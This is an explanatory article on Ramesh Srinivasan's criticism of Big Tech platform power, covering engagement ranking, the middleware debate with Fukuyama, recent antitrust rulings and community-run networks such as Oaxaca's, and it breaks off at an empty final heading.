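# Ramesh Srinivasan's critique of Big Tech and platform power

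## Who is Ramesh Srinivasan, and what does he say is wrong with Big Tech?

Ramesh Srinivasan (born 1976) is an American engineer, social scientist and professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He argues that a few technology firms control the data, attention and infrastructure on which public life depends, and that the public should govern them. He uses "Big Tech" to mean mainly Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Microsoft, and lately the leading developers of artificial intelligence. Much of his criticism concerns their platforms, services such as social networks and online marketplaces where people communicate or trade under the owner's rules. He is a different person from Dina Srinivasan, the antitrust scholar who writes about Facebook and digital advertising.

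Srinivasan studied industrial engineering at Stanford in the late 1990s and still has friends at the companies he criticizes. He then earned a master's degree at the MIT Media Lab and a doctorate in design at Harvard, and joined UCLA in 2005. He has written three books: *Whose Global Village?* (2017), on designing technology with communities outside the West; *After the Internet* (2017, with Adam Fish), on technology and activism; and *Beyond the Valley* (2019), his case against how Silicon Valley builds things. He is also openly partisan. He spoke publicly for Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign as a national surrogate, and he informally advises Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. In *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, a discussion on the website Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2021), he said that as a progressive he thinks "it's important that we go hard when we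 enter" and amend the policy afterwards. Some of his broader statements make more sense as opening positions of this kind.

### The fieldwork behind the complaint

Srinivasan calls himself an ethnographer, and his criticism of technology began with a two-year comparison of two villages in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. People in Ardhavaram, a village without literacy, received video cameras and recorded their own conditions, while people in Kesavaram kept to their usual spoken meetings. Srinivasan reported in 2012 that making and watching the videos helped the people of Ardhavaram agree on what they wanted and act on it. With only two villages, the study is better read as a case study than as a trial. He concluded that the cameras helped because the villagers used them for their own ends.

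He made a related argument about databases. Every database needs a scheme of categories, which computer scientists call an ontology, and whoever writes the scheme decides what the database can store. In a 2013 article, Srinivasan argued that the schemes in common digital systems follow Western habits of thought and can erase what other peoples know. He proposed a "fluid ontology", a scheme that designers develop with the community that will use it. He drew on his time with Native American communities, in rural India and in Zapatista territory in Mexico. He raised the same objection to internet.org, Facebook's project to bring more of the world online, which in his view did not serve local people's needs.

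*Beyond the Valley* extends this objection to the whole internet. It argues that a small group of wealthy technologists in Silicon Valley and China designs the services, while the people who use them contribute data but have no say. As alternatives, the book describes technologies that communities built for themselves, including a cell phone network that Indigenous towns in Oaxaca, Mexico, own and run. Srinivasan does not object to technology itself. He told Hendrix that the companies deserve credit for "some really amazing technologies", and in PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley*, a 2020 interview write-up, he does not ask anyone to delete their accounts.

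### Data, attention and infrastructure

Throughout the book and the interviews, Srinivasan argues that Big Tech firms collect data about people who never meaningfully agreed to it, rank content in a way that favors whatever is hateful or alarming, and own infrastructure that other people cannot realistically avoid using. Each criticism is familiar on its own, and his version is interesting because of how he connects them.

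Srinivasan wants more disclosure from technology companies, tighter rules on how they use and store personal information, and a crackdown on data brokers, the companies that buy and sell it. His standard example of the imbalance of power between companies and users is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. In a 2020 article for the Guardian, he described privacy as a matter of agency, "our capacity to hold power over our own lives". On that view, a company harms people when it can predict and steer their behavior, even if nobody leaks any facts about them.

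Most users did formally consent, by accepting the terms of service. Srinivasan's complaint that this consent was not meaningful depends on his claim about infrastructure. Someone whose customers, relatives and school groups are all on a service has much less choice about joining than someone who could easily refuse. If users are less dependent on these services than Srinivasan thinks, his complaint about consent is weaker too.

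Srinivasan's claim about attention concerns engagement ranking. A social network has far more posts than any user will read, so its software estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, react to it or keep watching, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. Srinivasan stresses that the estimate rests on correlation. The software needs only a record of what held similar people's attention before, not an analysis of what a post means or who the reader is. Posts that provoke outrage therefore rise if outrage holds people's attention. He told Hendrix that the algorithms at most big technology companies, not only Facebook, favor content that is "negative", "hateful" and "arousal optimized". He described the result to PBS SoCal as a filtered reality "computationally designed to lock our attention in".

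Srinivasan thinks removing bad posts will not fix the problem, because even after moderators take down the most egregious material, the platform's ranking will still promote heinous material that remains. This is one of his reasons for doubting the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for middleware, independent software that would filter or rank content in the platform's place.

Advertising ties the parts together. Srinivasan describes the links in different places and seldom lays them end to end, but the loop runs roughly like this:

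1. People search, click, scroll and pause, and the firm keeps a record.
2. The record improves the firm's guesses about what will hold each person's attention and which advertisement might get a response.
3. Longer visits give the firm more space to sell, and better guesses let it charge advertisers more for that space.
4. The revenue pays for expansion into new services and new countries.
5. Expansion brings in more users, who leave more records and have fewer places to go instead.

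He leaves the fourth step mostly implicit. He speaks of a company worth more than a trillion dollars that wants to "blanket the entire wider internet", without explaining where the money for that comes from. The loop also fits some of his targets much better than others, and treating "Big Tech" as a single villain hides this difference. Google and Facebook depend on advertising, but Apple sells devices, Microsoft sells software, and Amazon earns its money largely from shopping and from renting out computing power. His case against those three has to rest mostly on the claim about infrastructure.

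As an example of targeting, Srinivasan told Hendrix in 2021 that he kept getting advertisements for cancer and diabetes treatments, although he had recently seen a doctor and was very healthy. He saw them as "predictions of scary nightmares" rather than predictions about his health, and said the system was after "what will get you freaked out". An advertising system that rewards whatever draws a reaction could well produce this. But a drug company may simply have paid to reach every man in his forties in Los Angeles. Such crude targeting would mean that the firms' data gives them less power over people than he fears. His experience alone can't show which explanation is right. The example also blurs the difference between advertisements, which appear when somebody pays for the slot, and ordinary posts, which rise when ranking software predicts a reaction.

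Srinivasan draws his evidence about infrastructure mostly from its failures. Facebook had suffered a major outage just before the 2021 discussion, and he compared it to the failure of the Texas electrical grid during severe weather. He argues that services that answer to private interests tend to fail when the public most needs them. He worries about the corporate takeover of "all things digital" because almost everything in people's lives now passes through these systems. People stay partly because of the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join.

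Srinivasan argues that people depend on the platforms much as they depend on a power grid, but that the owners have taken on none of a power company's duties. He is scornful when the companies describe themselves as infrastructure. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has called the platform the world's "social infrastructure". PBS SoCal quotes Srinivasan dismissing such talk as "a branding campaign that claims publicness" while it serves private interests.

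Srinivasan finds the gap widest in Big Tech's expansion abroad. Citing Jessica Gonzalez of the advocacy group Free Press, he told Hendrix that Facebook directs most of its moderation at English, although English makes up only about 10% of its traffic. He also insists that the people a company of this reach can harm are not a single public. Teenage girls whose depression critics connect to Instagram, which Facebook owns, have little in common with human rights workers in Myanmar, and a rule written for one group may not help the other.

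### Does engagement ranking favor hostile content?

The claim about attention is the easiest of the three to test. It contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that ranking for engagement shows people more hostile content than they would otherwise see, and the second is that seeing this content changes their politics.

Good evidence supports the claim about content, at least on one platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the ranking algorithm of Twitter (now X). They pre-registered the audit, committing to their questions and methods in advance so that they could not look for a convenient result afterwards. They compared the engagement-based algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first regardless of how users are predicted to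 react. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

In the audit, Milli and colleagues also asked users which posts they wanted to see, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. This undercuts the usual defense of engagement ranking, that it merely gives people what they want, because people evidently react to posts they would rather not see. Srinivasan had said something close to this two years earlier, when he asked whether a "toxic sympathetic nervous system on steroids model" was the only way to make money and invited the companies to run tests and find out.

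The researchers then explored one such alternative, a feed that ranks posts by what users say they want. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility toward the other side, but it may also have contained more content that agreed with what the user already believed. Srinivasan worries both that feeds make people hostile and that they leave people without a common picture of events, and this result suggests that reducing the hostility could make the separation worse.

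The audit covered Twitter, which was never one of the five big firms, whereas Srinivasan makes his claim about most of them. Any company that sells advertising in a feed has a similar commercial incentive, so it would be surprising if Twitter were alone. But each company writes its own ranking software and changes it often, so an audit of one system in one period cannot establish what the others do.

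Testing the claim about politics requires an experiment in which researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen people and later compare their opinions or votes with those of people whose feeds stayed the same. Milli and colleagues come closest, with users who reported feeling worse about their political opponents. But irritation at a post may fade within hours, and it is weak evidence of a changed vote. When Srinivasan talks about feeds and democracy, he tends to move from the earlier claim to the political one without distinguishing them.

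Srinivasan's own earlier research suggests some caution here. Many commentators credited Twitter and Facebook for the 2011 uprising in Egypt, but he stressed that people from poorer neighborhoods who turned up in person had been crucial to keeping the protests going. He also warned that retweets gave a distorted picture of events on the ground. If enthusiasts overestimated how much platforms helped to free Egypt, critics may also be overestimating how much they inflame the United States.

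### His comments on the 2026 elections

In October 2026, Srinivasan spoke to the Los Angeles Times about Proposition 40, a California ballot measure to tax billionaires. Campaigners were paying social media personalities to take sides on it. According to UCLA's *California's billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters*, he warned that personalized feeds, AI and targeted messages can show voters vastly different information, making it harder to reach a shared understanding of an issue.

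Paid influencers fit his argument fairly well. Campaigns have long hired celebrities, but they now also recruit smaller creators, some with fewer than 100,000 followers, to reach more tailored audiences, the Associated Press reported in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*. A campaign that does this needs no personal data of its own, because the creator's followers have already sorted themselves by interest. Followers also may not know that the creator was paid. Shaka Smith, a Los Angeles influencer, opened his endorsement of Tom Steyer for governor by telling more than 700,000 followers that it was an ad. Others allegedly didn't disclose their payments, and the state's campaign finance regulator was investigating several cases. California has required disclosure since 2023, but the regulator has to seek a court order to enforce the law, which can take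 months. A bill by the Democratic legislator Marc Berman would let the regulator directly impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

In November, after the vote, Srinivasan discussed AI-made advertising in an interview with CalMatters, a nonprofit California newsroom. Campaigns across the country had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project researchers cited in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters* (Amos, 2026). Republican groups accounted for about 80% of those ads. Many were jokes, such as one that showed Steve Hilton, who ran for governor, as a gladiator before a packed coliseum. Others looked real, such as a mailer in a San Diego suburb that showed a male school board candidate behind a desk and his female opponent at a bake sale that never took place.

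Srinivasan told Amos that he worries less about "AI slop", the low-quality synthetic material that now turns up almost everywhere, than about the use of AI to create and promote what could almost be called propaganda. According to UCLA's summary of the interview, *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*, he called for greater oversight of social media platforms and AI companies, especially of how they collect personal data and use it to target voters with tailored content.

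Other scholars share his view that fakery is the lesser problem, but they identify a different main one. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that deception is not the main harm of AI-made media. AI can erode public trust even when nobody is fooled, and without any targeting. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told Axios that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on. She thought Ken Paxton, the Texas Republican, took an unnecessary risk by using AI against an opponent whose real quotes would have served Paxton better.

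If Kreps is right, voters' dislike of AI propaganda puts some limit on what it can achieve. The California results don't contradict her. Hilton lost, and so did Steyer, who paid influencers and spent more than $215 million of his own money on the race. Candidates lose for many reasons, so neither defeat shows that the messages had no effect. But campaign spending is evidence of little beyond what campaigns believe about persuasion.

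## Would antitrust, utility regulation or more competition reduce the platforms' power?

In 2021 Srinivasan and Fukuyama, who teaches at Stanford, debated remedies in the *Journal of Democracy*. Fukuyama opened the exchange in April with *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). His worry, narrower than Srinivasan's, was that the largest platforms can amplify some voices and silence others on a scale that can alter major political outcomes. He thinks a democracy should not have to trust whoever owns them.

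Fukuyama considered four common remedies and found them all inadequate. Richard Reisman, a writer on technology policy who favors Fukuyama's approach, set out the reasons in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (2021). Antitrust, the law against monopolies, deals with economic harm rather than harm to political debate. If a court broke up Facebook, network effects could let a "baby Facebook" quickly grow as large as its parent. Government regulation of content would fail because Americans are too polarized to agree on what counts as balanced. Letting users take their data to another service raises disputes over who owns the data, and each platform's data is different. Privacy law is hard to enforce, and the existing platforms already hold huge databases.

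Fukuyama proposed middleware instead. The law would require platforms to let independent companies filter, label or rank the content users see, and each user would choose a company. One person might choose a newspaper's filter and another a church's. The platforms would have to share advertising revenue with these companies, which have no other obvious source of income.

### Would middleware change what people see?

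The journal published the replies in July. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) argued that middleware alone could not address the harms of the platforms' business model. Dipayan Ghosh was co-directing a project on platforms and democracy at Harvard at the time. In his discussion with Hendrix that October, Srinivasan summarized their case as two objections: handing moderation to outsiders leaves engagement ranking in place, and a market of filtering companies has no duty to the public. He thought it odd to expect a market to repair what he saw as a market failure.

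Whether the objection about ranking succeeds depends on which kind of middleware Fukuyama means. The mildest kind he describes in his reply in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) is an add-on that labels content, much like NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates the credibility of news sources. The most extensive kind takes over the whole interface and presents the platform's material in a completely different way.

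Srinivasan's objection is strong against the light version. A label may make a reader more skeptical of an inflammatory post, but the platform's software still puts the post at the top of the feed. The objection doesn't describe the full version, which would let users replace that software. Someone who disliked what engagement ranking showed them could choose a company that ranked posts by date, or by what users say they want to see, as in the experimental feed that Milli and colleagues tested on Twitter.

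By the time Fukuyama replied, he had given up on the full version because his group had concluded that only the lighter kind was politically feasible, so the objection applies to the proposal he was then defending. Nathalie Maréchal, another critic in the exchange, pointed out that under the full version, middleware companies funded by a share of advertising revenue would still have a reason to maximize engagement. Users who switched could therefore end up with much the same ranking as Facebook's.

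Srinivasan's other objection, about public duty, is harder to settle because he and Fukuyama disagree about who may define the public interest. Fukuyama replied that Ghosh and Srinivasan, along with two other critics, had overlooked "the illegitimacy of using either public or private power" to suppress toxic content. The US First Amendment protects falsehoods and hateful opinions unless they incite violence or crime. Fukuyama therefore thinks policy may legitimately limit the artificial amplification of such speech, but may not aim to eliminate it. He singled out Ghosh and Srinivasan for wanting to "stamp out hate speech even on small platforms", which he could not reconcile with the Constitution.

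This is a good answer to anyone who wants the government to order lawful posts taken down, but a much weaker one to complaints about ranking, because Fukuyama himself accepts that amplification is a proper target. The two men are closer on that point than their exchange suggests, but they disagree about who should do the ranking instead. Srinivasan wants organizations dedicated to the public interest to do it, though his own point that there is no single public makes Fukuyama's variety of filters look more attractive. Srinivasan did see some use for middleware as part of a larger plan. He suggested, for example, that Facebook pay good journalists in Burma to lead moderation there, in place of hidden and exploited workers in the Philippines.

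Fukuyama also defended middleware as "the most politically realistic way forward", because it does not obviously favor one party. He still held this position in *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (2023). The record since then is discouraging. NewsGuard, his own example of the mild kind of middleware, has ended up in court over an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that in October 2026 appeals judges questioned the company's lawyer about the harm done by the investigation and by a merger settlement in the advertising industry. A company that decides what millions of people see would probably attract more trouble than one that only rates news sites.

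### Privacy, transparency and the utility model

Ghosh and Srinivasan wanted a broader program of consumer privacy, algorithmic transparency and competition policy. Privacy came first, to give people a legal basis for owning and controlling their personal data. Transparency would open the ranking software to scrutiny, and competition policy would address the companies' size. The program follows from their diagnosis that the companies profit by profiling people and selling their attention. If that is right, limits on profiling would make holding people's attention less profitable, no matter who moderates the content.

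Fukuyama agreed that platforms abuse privacy, but doubted that privacy law would weaken them. He wrote in answer to Maréchal that Facebook and Google already have their data, so limits on future collection might hurt new competitors more. This is a serious objection to a rule that only restricts collection, but a weaker one if the rule also restricts how companies use the data they already hold.

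Ghosh and Srinivasan went further than most critics of Big Tech on competition. According to Reisman, they wrote that the dominant platforms "are indeed natural monopolies" and that governments should regulate them as utilities. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Water is the standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes down the same street. Governments usually accept the single supplier and impose duties on it, such as serving everyone on equal terms at a price the regulator approves.

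Platforms fit this definition only in part. Software does get cheaper per user as it spreads, but people stay on Facebook mainly because of the network effect, which raises the value of the service instead of lowering its cost. The difference matters because many companies can share a communications network if they agree on a common standard, whereas splitting a water main among ten competitors would be very expensive. Email, for example, has no natural monopolist even though almost everyone uses it.

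Price control would also do little for a service that is free to use. Ghosh and Josh Simons had already argued for a more flexible idea of a utility in *Utilities for Democracy* (2020), which treats Facebook and Google as infrastructure of the public sphere whose design and operation should serve the public good. *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes applying utility regulation to targeted advertising, which it identifies as the main cause of the problem. This version suits Srinivasan's argument best because it changes the incentive behind engagement ranking without requiring officials to decide which posts are acceptable.

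Classifying platforms as utilities would guarantee very little on its own, though. Electricity is the standard example of a utility, yet the Texas grid failed. If private interests were to blame, as Srinivasan thinks, the quality of the regulator matters at least as much as utility status.

### The Bell System, Ello and the user with 200 contacts

At the 2021 discussion, Reisman offered Srinivasan a more hopeful precedent. He had worked for the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, before the government broke it up in the 1980s. He recalled that Bell's laboratories did wonderful work that never became products, and that nobody else could connect anything to the network. In his account, a well-designed breakup then led to a great deal of competition and invention. He suggested doing something similar to Facebook by spinning off its filtering business and leaving the rest as a "connectivity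 utility". The filtering code would be open source, so other companies could build competing services on it.

Srinivasan found the comparison interesting but had little faith that new companies would care more about the public interest. He also doubted that anyone could persuade Facebook to release its code. His main argument was the network effect. People are on Facebook "for one another", he said, and Facebook's products together had about 3.7 billion users. He recalled Ello, a social network that people had joined in large numbers some years earlier and then abandoned. It was hard to imagine another Ello competing with a company of that size.

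A hypothetical example shows the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose a user has 200 contacts, of whom 190 use only the incumbent and 10 use only a new rival. Each contact the user can reach is worth one point. The rival is better in every other respect, which is worth 30 points.

| | Value of the incumbent | Value of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The networks are separate | 190 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
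| The networks are interoperable | 200 | 200 + 30 = 230 |

With separate networks, the user stays, and would switch only if the rival were better by more than 180 points. Everyone would be better off if all 200 contacts moved together, but nobody gains by going first. Interoperability lets people on one service exchange posts and messages with people on the other. The user can then leave without losing any contacts, and so chooses the better service.

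Now suppose a court splits the incumbent into two halves that don't connect, with 95 of the user's contacts on each. Each half is worth 95 points to the user, and the rival is still worth 40. The user is worse off, and once one half gets ahead, people have a reason to move to it. This is the situation in Fukuyama's "baby Facebook" example. This kind of breakup works only if the court also requires the halves to connect.

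So Srinivasan's network-effects argument counts against splitting a single network and in favor of utility regulation, especially a duty to interoperate. He has not drawn this conclusion himself. He told Hendrix that he and Ghosh wanted to explore utility-based models "and, or" antitrust-based ones. The argument is much weaker against two other kinds of breakup. Separating Instagram from Facebook would leave each with its own enormous network, creating the kind of rival Ello could not become. Reisman's plan keeps the network whole and introduces competition only in filtering. Ello's failure is not evidence against this plan, because users could switch to a new filtering company without their friends.

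The Bell breakup combined antitrust with utility regulation, so it supports the case for utility duties as well as the case for breakups. The resulting local telephone companies remained regulated monopolies and had to connect competing long-distance carriers on equal terms.

Interoperability creates a privacy risk that Srinivasan should take seriously. To show a user's friends' posts on another service, the incumbent has to send those friends' data to a company they never chose. Cambridge Analytica got data about people's friends in much this way. Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who used to work at Google, supports middleware, but Keller's contribution to *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) lists friends' privacy among four problems that its supporters have yet to solve. The others are whether outsiders can process so much data, how they will make money, and who will pay for judging all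 the content.

Other critics oppose breakups because they think consumers would pay more. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made this case to Knowledge at Wharton in March 2019. He was responding to Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up Big Tech, not to Srinivasan. The plan would have barred owners of large marketplaces from selling their own goods there. Hovenkamp pointed out that Amazon sold its own batteries for 10% to 50% less than the big brands. He argued that the ban would raise prices for shoppers and benefit other large companies. He thought the plan failed to identify who was being harmed and who was benefiting, although he saw some merit in reversing mergers that had removed possible rivals.

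Hovenkamp's battery example is a good argument against one part of Warren's plan, but it has little bearing on Srinivasan's complaint about feeds, which are already free and allegedly harm privacy and public debate. Hovenkamp also said that small companies can survive network effects by specializing, as dating sites for older people or particular religions do. But people use dating sites to meet strangers, and a niche service wouldn't help someone keep up with 190 existing friends.

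### What the courts have done

Srinivasan and Fukuyama made their arguments before any of the big American cases had reached a verdict. Since then, US enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In two of those cases, they did prove that Google broke the law.

The oldest case concerns search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, as Vaheesan (2026) notes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. In September 2025 he refused both requests, partly because he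 expected competition from AI. He instead banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Both sides have appealed. They asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The second Google case concerns online advertising technology. Website publishers use a Google program called DFP to manage their advertising space, and a Google exchange called AdX auctions that space to advertisers. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two, so publishers who needed AdX also had to use DFP. The government wanted Google to sell both. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order the sale, ABC News reported in *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

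Her reasons were largely practical. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a breakup would be too complex and disruptive, and she criticized the government for not having secured a buyer. Instead, Google must let DFP work with rival exchanges in the same way it works with Google's own, and must stop favoring its own exchange when it places advertisers' bids. A court-appointed monitor will supervise this for six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for. Google is appealing, and in September the Justice Department left open whether it would appeal too.

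Equal access for rivals under public supervision is much closer to utility regulation than to a breakup. Brinkema has in effect used antitrust law to impose a temporary version of Srinivasan's utility model on one part of Google's business. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, thinks both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. The European Commission also concluded that only a sale would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

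Before Brinkema's ruling, Justice Department lawyers warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". A utility regulator overseeing a social network's ranking would have the same problem, which is one reason Srinivasan also wants outside audits.

The case against Meta matters most for his argument because it is about social networks. The FTC wanted to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently holds a monopoly, since TikTok and YouTube now compete for the same users. The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it urged the court to reinstate the case, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

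Meta's defense challenges the idea that people are on its platforms for one another. The company told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If each contact in the invented example were worth only 0.15 points, the incumbent would be worth 28.5 points to the user and the rival 31.5, so the user would leave even without interoperability. This is a crude test, because a few posts from close friends may matter more than hundreds from strangers, and people also depend on Facebook for groups and messages. But TikTok became enormous without first persuading everyone's friends to move, which Srinivasan's Ello argument can't easily explain.

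TikTok's success gives little support to the hope that competition would improve the feeds. TikTok uses its own recommendations to compete for attention, and Meta has responded by showing people more posts from strangers. Srinivasan's doubt that new companies would serve the public interest has held up better than his doubt that they could compete.

In the next case, the FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, for example by pushing their products down its search results. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), although Amazon and the FTC have been arguing over whether to postpone it. The case fits Srinivasan's claim about infrastructure, since many sellers can't realistically avoid Amazon. Hovenkamp's question about who is being harmed will also be hardest to avoid here, because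 the FTC says Amazon's rules raise the prices that he credits the company with keeping low.

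## What would public accountability and democratic governance of platforms involve?

Srinivasan doubts that new companies would look after the public any better than the old ones, so his program depends on giving the public a say over whichever companies dominate. He and Ghosh made a general case for this in *A new social contract for technology* (2022). They accuse technology companies of invading privacy, threatening traditional forms of work and the economic security that came with them, and weakening democracy and the free press. They propose principles that both technology corporations and states would have to follow.

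In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, usually an imagined one, that explains why people should obey a government. John Locke, for example, thought people would accept rulers only in exchange for protection of their rights. The idea applies to a company only if the company governs people and doesn't merely sell them something. Facebook and Amazon come close to governing when they write rules for their users and sellers, decide who has broken those rules and ban offenders. If that counts as government, the people under the rules can fairly ask for what they would ask of a state, including rights and some way to change the rules.

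An obvious objection to comparing platforms to governments is that people can choose not to join Facebook, while hardly anyone chooses their state. The strength of this objection depends on how hard it is to leave a platform, as does the strength of Srinivasan's complaint about consent. Someone who opens TikTok to pass the time can leave easily, and "government" seems too strong a word for that relationship. This is awkward for Srinivasan because his complaint about engagement ranking applies at least as much to entertainment feeds as to services people can't do without.

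### The digital bill of rights

In June 2020 Srinivasan and Rene Bermudez wrote a CNN opinion article, *How Silicon Valley Is Putting Our Rights at Risk*, which UCLA (2020) presented as a case for his digital bill of rights. A longer UCLA summary, *Ramesh Srinivasan*, describes what the bill would involve. People could find out which companies collect data about them, what they collect and why. The public would govern and audit algorithms, including facial recognition systems. Companies would pay people for their data, and the government would actively investigate the largest firms for antitrust violations.

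The article appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when rumors about the virus were spreading online. Facebook had hired fact-checkers certified by a network at Poynter, a journalism institute. Srinivasan and Bermudez objected that Facebook's engineers and executives still had the final say on what counted as true. They compared the software behind social media feeds to the programs that technology companies sell to police departments, because both are hidden from the people they affect. The comparison is a good reason for a social contract to bind states as well as companies.

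Disclosure is the easiest of these rights to defend and probably the weakest. It follows from Srinivasan's view of privacy as agency, because people can hardly resist being steered if they don't know it is happening. But most people click past long privacy notices, and a clearer notice wouldn't give them another platform to use.

Payment for data fits badly with the rest of the program. Srinivasan and Bermudez say that people's data "are ours and no one else's", yet they also describe data as traces of relationships. A message between two friends is about both of them, and it isn't clear which friend may sell it. Payment would also give people with little money a reason to hand over more data, and give companies a better excuse to use the data however they liked. If the worry is that companies steer people, limits on what they may do with data would help more than payment.

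Srinivasan and Bermudez ask for "greater transparency and oversight, if not public governance" of algorithms. Public governance would go much further than transparency and oversight. An auditor can compare a platform's feed with a chronological one, as Milli and colleagues did, and publish the finding that the platform promotes hostile posts, but the company can still leave its feed unchanged. Under public governance, somebody outside the company could order a change and would have to decide how much hostility is too much. In the United States, that decision would face Fukuyama's free-speech objection.

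Demanding audits alone is no longer radical. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year, although the platforms choose and pay the auditors.

### Moderators and shareholders

Srinivasan went further in his 2021 discussion with Hendrix, saying he wanted public-interest organizations to take charge of auditing, content moderation and design. Including design meant that the public should get to ask whether a technology ought to exist at all, and he preferred San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to attempts to make the software less racist. He said that companies unwilling to publish their source code could at least share the "heuristics", or rules of thumb, behind it, and that outsiders could still influence how companies design their ranking and data collection.

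The local journalists Srinivasan wanted Facebook to hire in Myanmar would have shared in all three jobs. A journalist in Yangon will recognize a coded threat that a contractor in the Philippines misses. But Myanmar's army had seized power eight months before he made the suggestion, and it was jailing journalists. A government can threaten well-known moderators inside the country far more easily than anonymous ones abroad. Facebook would also be paying the people who audited it, and the European audits have the same weakness.

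Maréchal, who then worked at Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on human rights, said at the same event that founders' control of their companies stood in the way of everything else. Some technology companies issue shares with unequal votes. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares and each of the 15 carries ten votes, while the other 85 carry one vote each. The founder casts 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, and can't be outvoted. Zuckerberg had this kind of control at Facebook and also chaired the board that was supposed to supervise him as chief executive. Maréchal called this combination "an insurmountable barrier" and wanted the law to abolish the special shares or make them expire. Srinivasan said he completely agreed, adding that even someone who thought of shareholders as a democratic body couldn't do so in a company like this.

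Founders' voting control is a smaller obstacle to platform reform than some claim. It can block voluntary reforms but not court orders, several of which Google now has to obey. Giving every share an equal vote would also shift power to other investors, most of whom bought their shares to make money and may like engagement ranking as much as the founder does. Users who own no shares would still have no say.

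### The phone network in Oaxaca

*Beyond the Valley* was supposed to show what users could run for themselves. Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder and was interviewed for the book about cooperative start-ups, reviewed it for *Times Higher Education* in October 2019. He liked its global range but wanted more on what users could run, and complained that it left "sophisticated proposals" to others. The first 16 of its 25 chapters were a mostly American critique that he thought newspaper readers already knew, and fewer than 100 of its more than 300 pages dealt with examples abroad.

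Srinivasan's later work partly answers this complaint. It sets out demands in the digital bill of rights and offers a legal tool in the 2021 utility model. Neither the CNN article nor the discussion with Hendrix specifies who would sit on a public-interest body, who would pay its members or how the public could remove them. His best example for such questions is still the phone network in Oaxaca, because people there have had to answer them.

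*In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples*, which Srinivasan adapted from the book, describes the network in detail. Large phone companies had judged the mountain villages of Oaxaca too remote and poor to be worth serving. A nonprofit, Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), helped the villages build their own service. Each community owns its cell equipment and buys an internet connection, which carries the long-distance calls. Residents settle shared questions in assemblies of up to several hundred people, and all member communities attend TIC's own assemblies.

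The community decides who manages its network, how it runs and what it costs, according to *Community Cellular Networks in Oaxaca, Mexico*, a project description from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The ITU counts 14 operating communities that cover 63 localities, which explains why Srinivasan writes of both "fourteen participating towns" and 63 communities. He reports more than 3,500 users and eight paid employees. In *Autonomous and Indigenous Networks Across The World*, he also describes collaborating with Rhizomatica, the nonprofit that helped set up the network.

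Users paid 42 pesos a month, about $2, and most of the money stayed in the community to pay for the internet connection, electricity and labor. If all 3,500 users paid, the fees would come to 147,000 pesos a month, or an average of 10,500 pesos (about $500) for each of the 14 operating communities. Talea de Castro, the first town to build a network, voted to spend 400,000 pesos of municipal money on equipment. An average community would need more than three years of fees to cover that, even if running the service cost nothing.

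### Why Talea switched to Movistar

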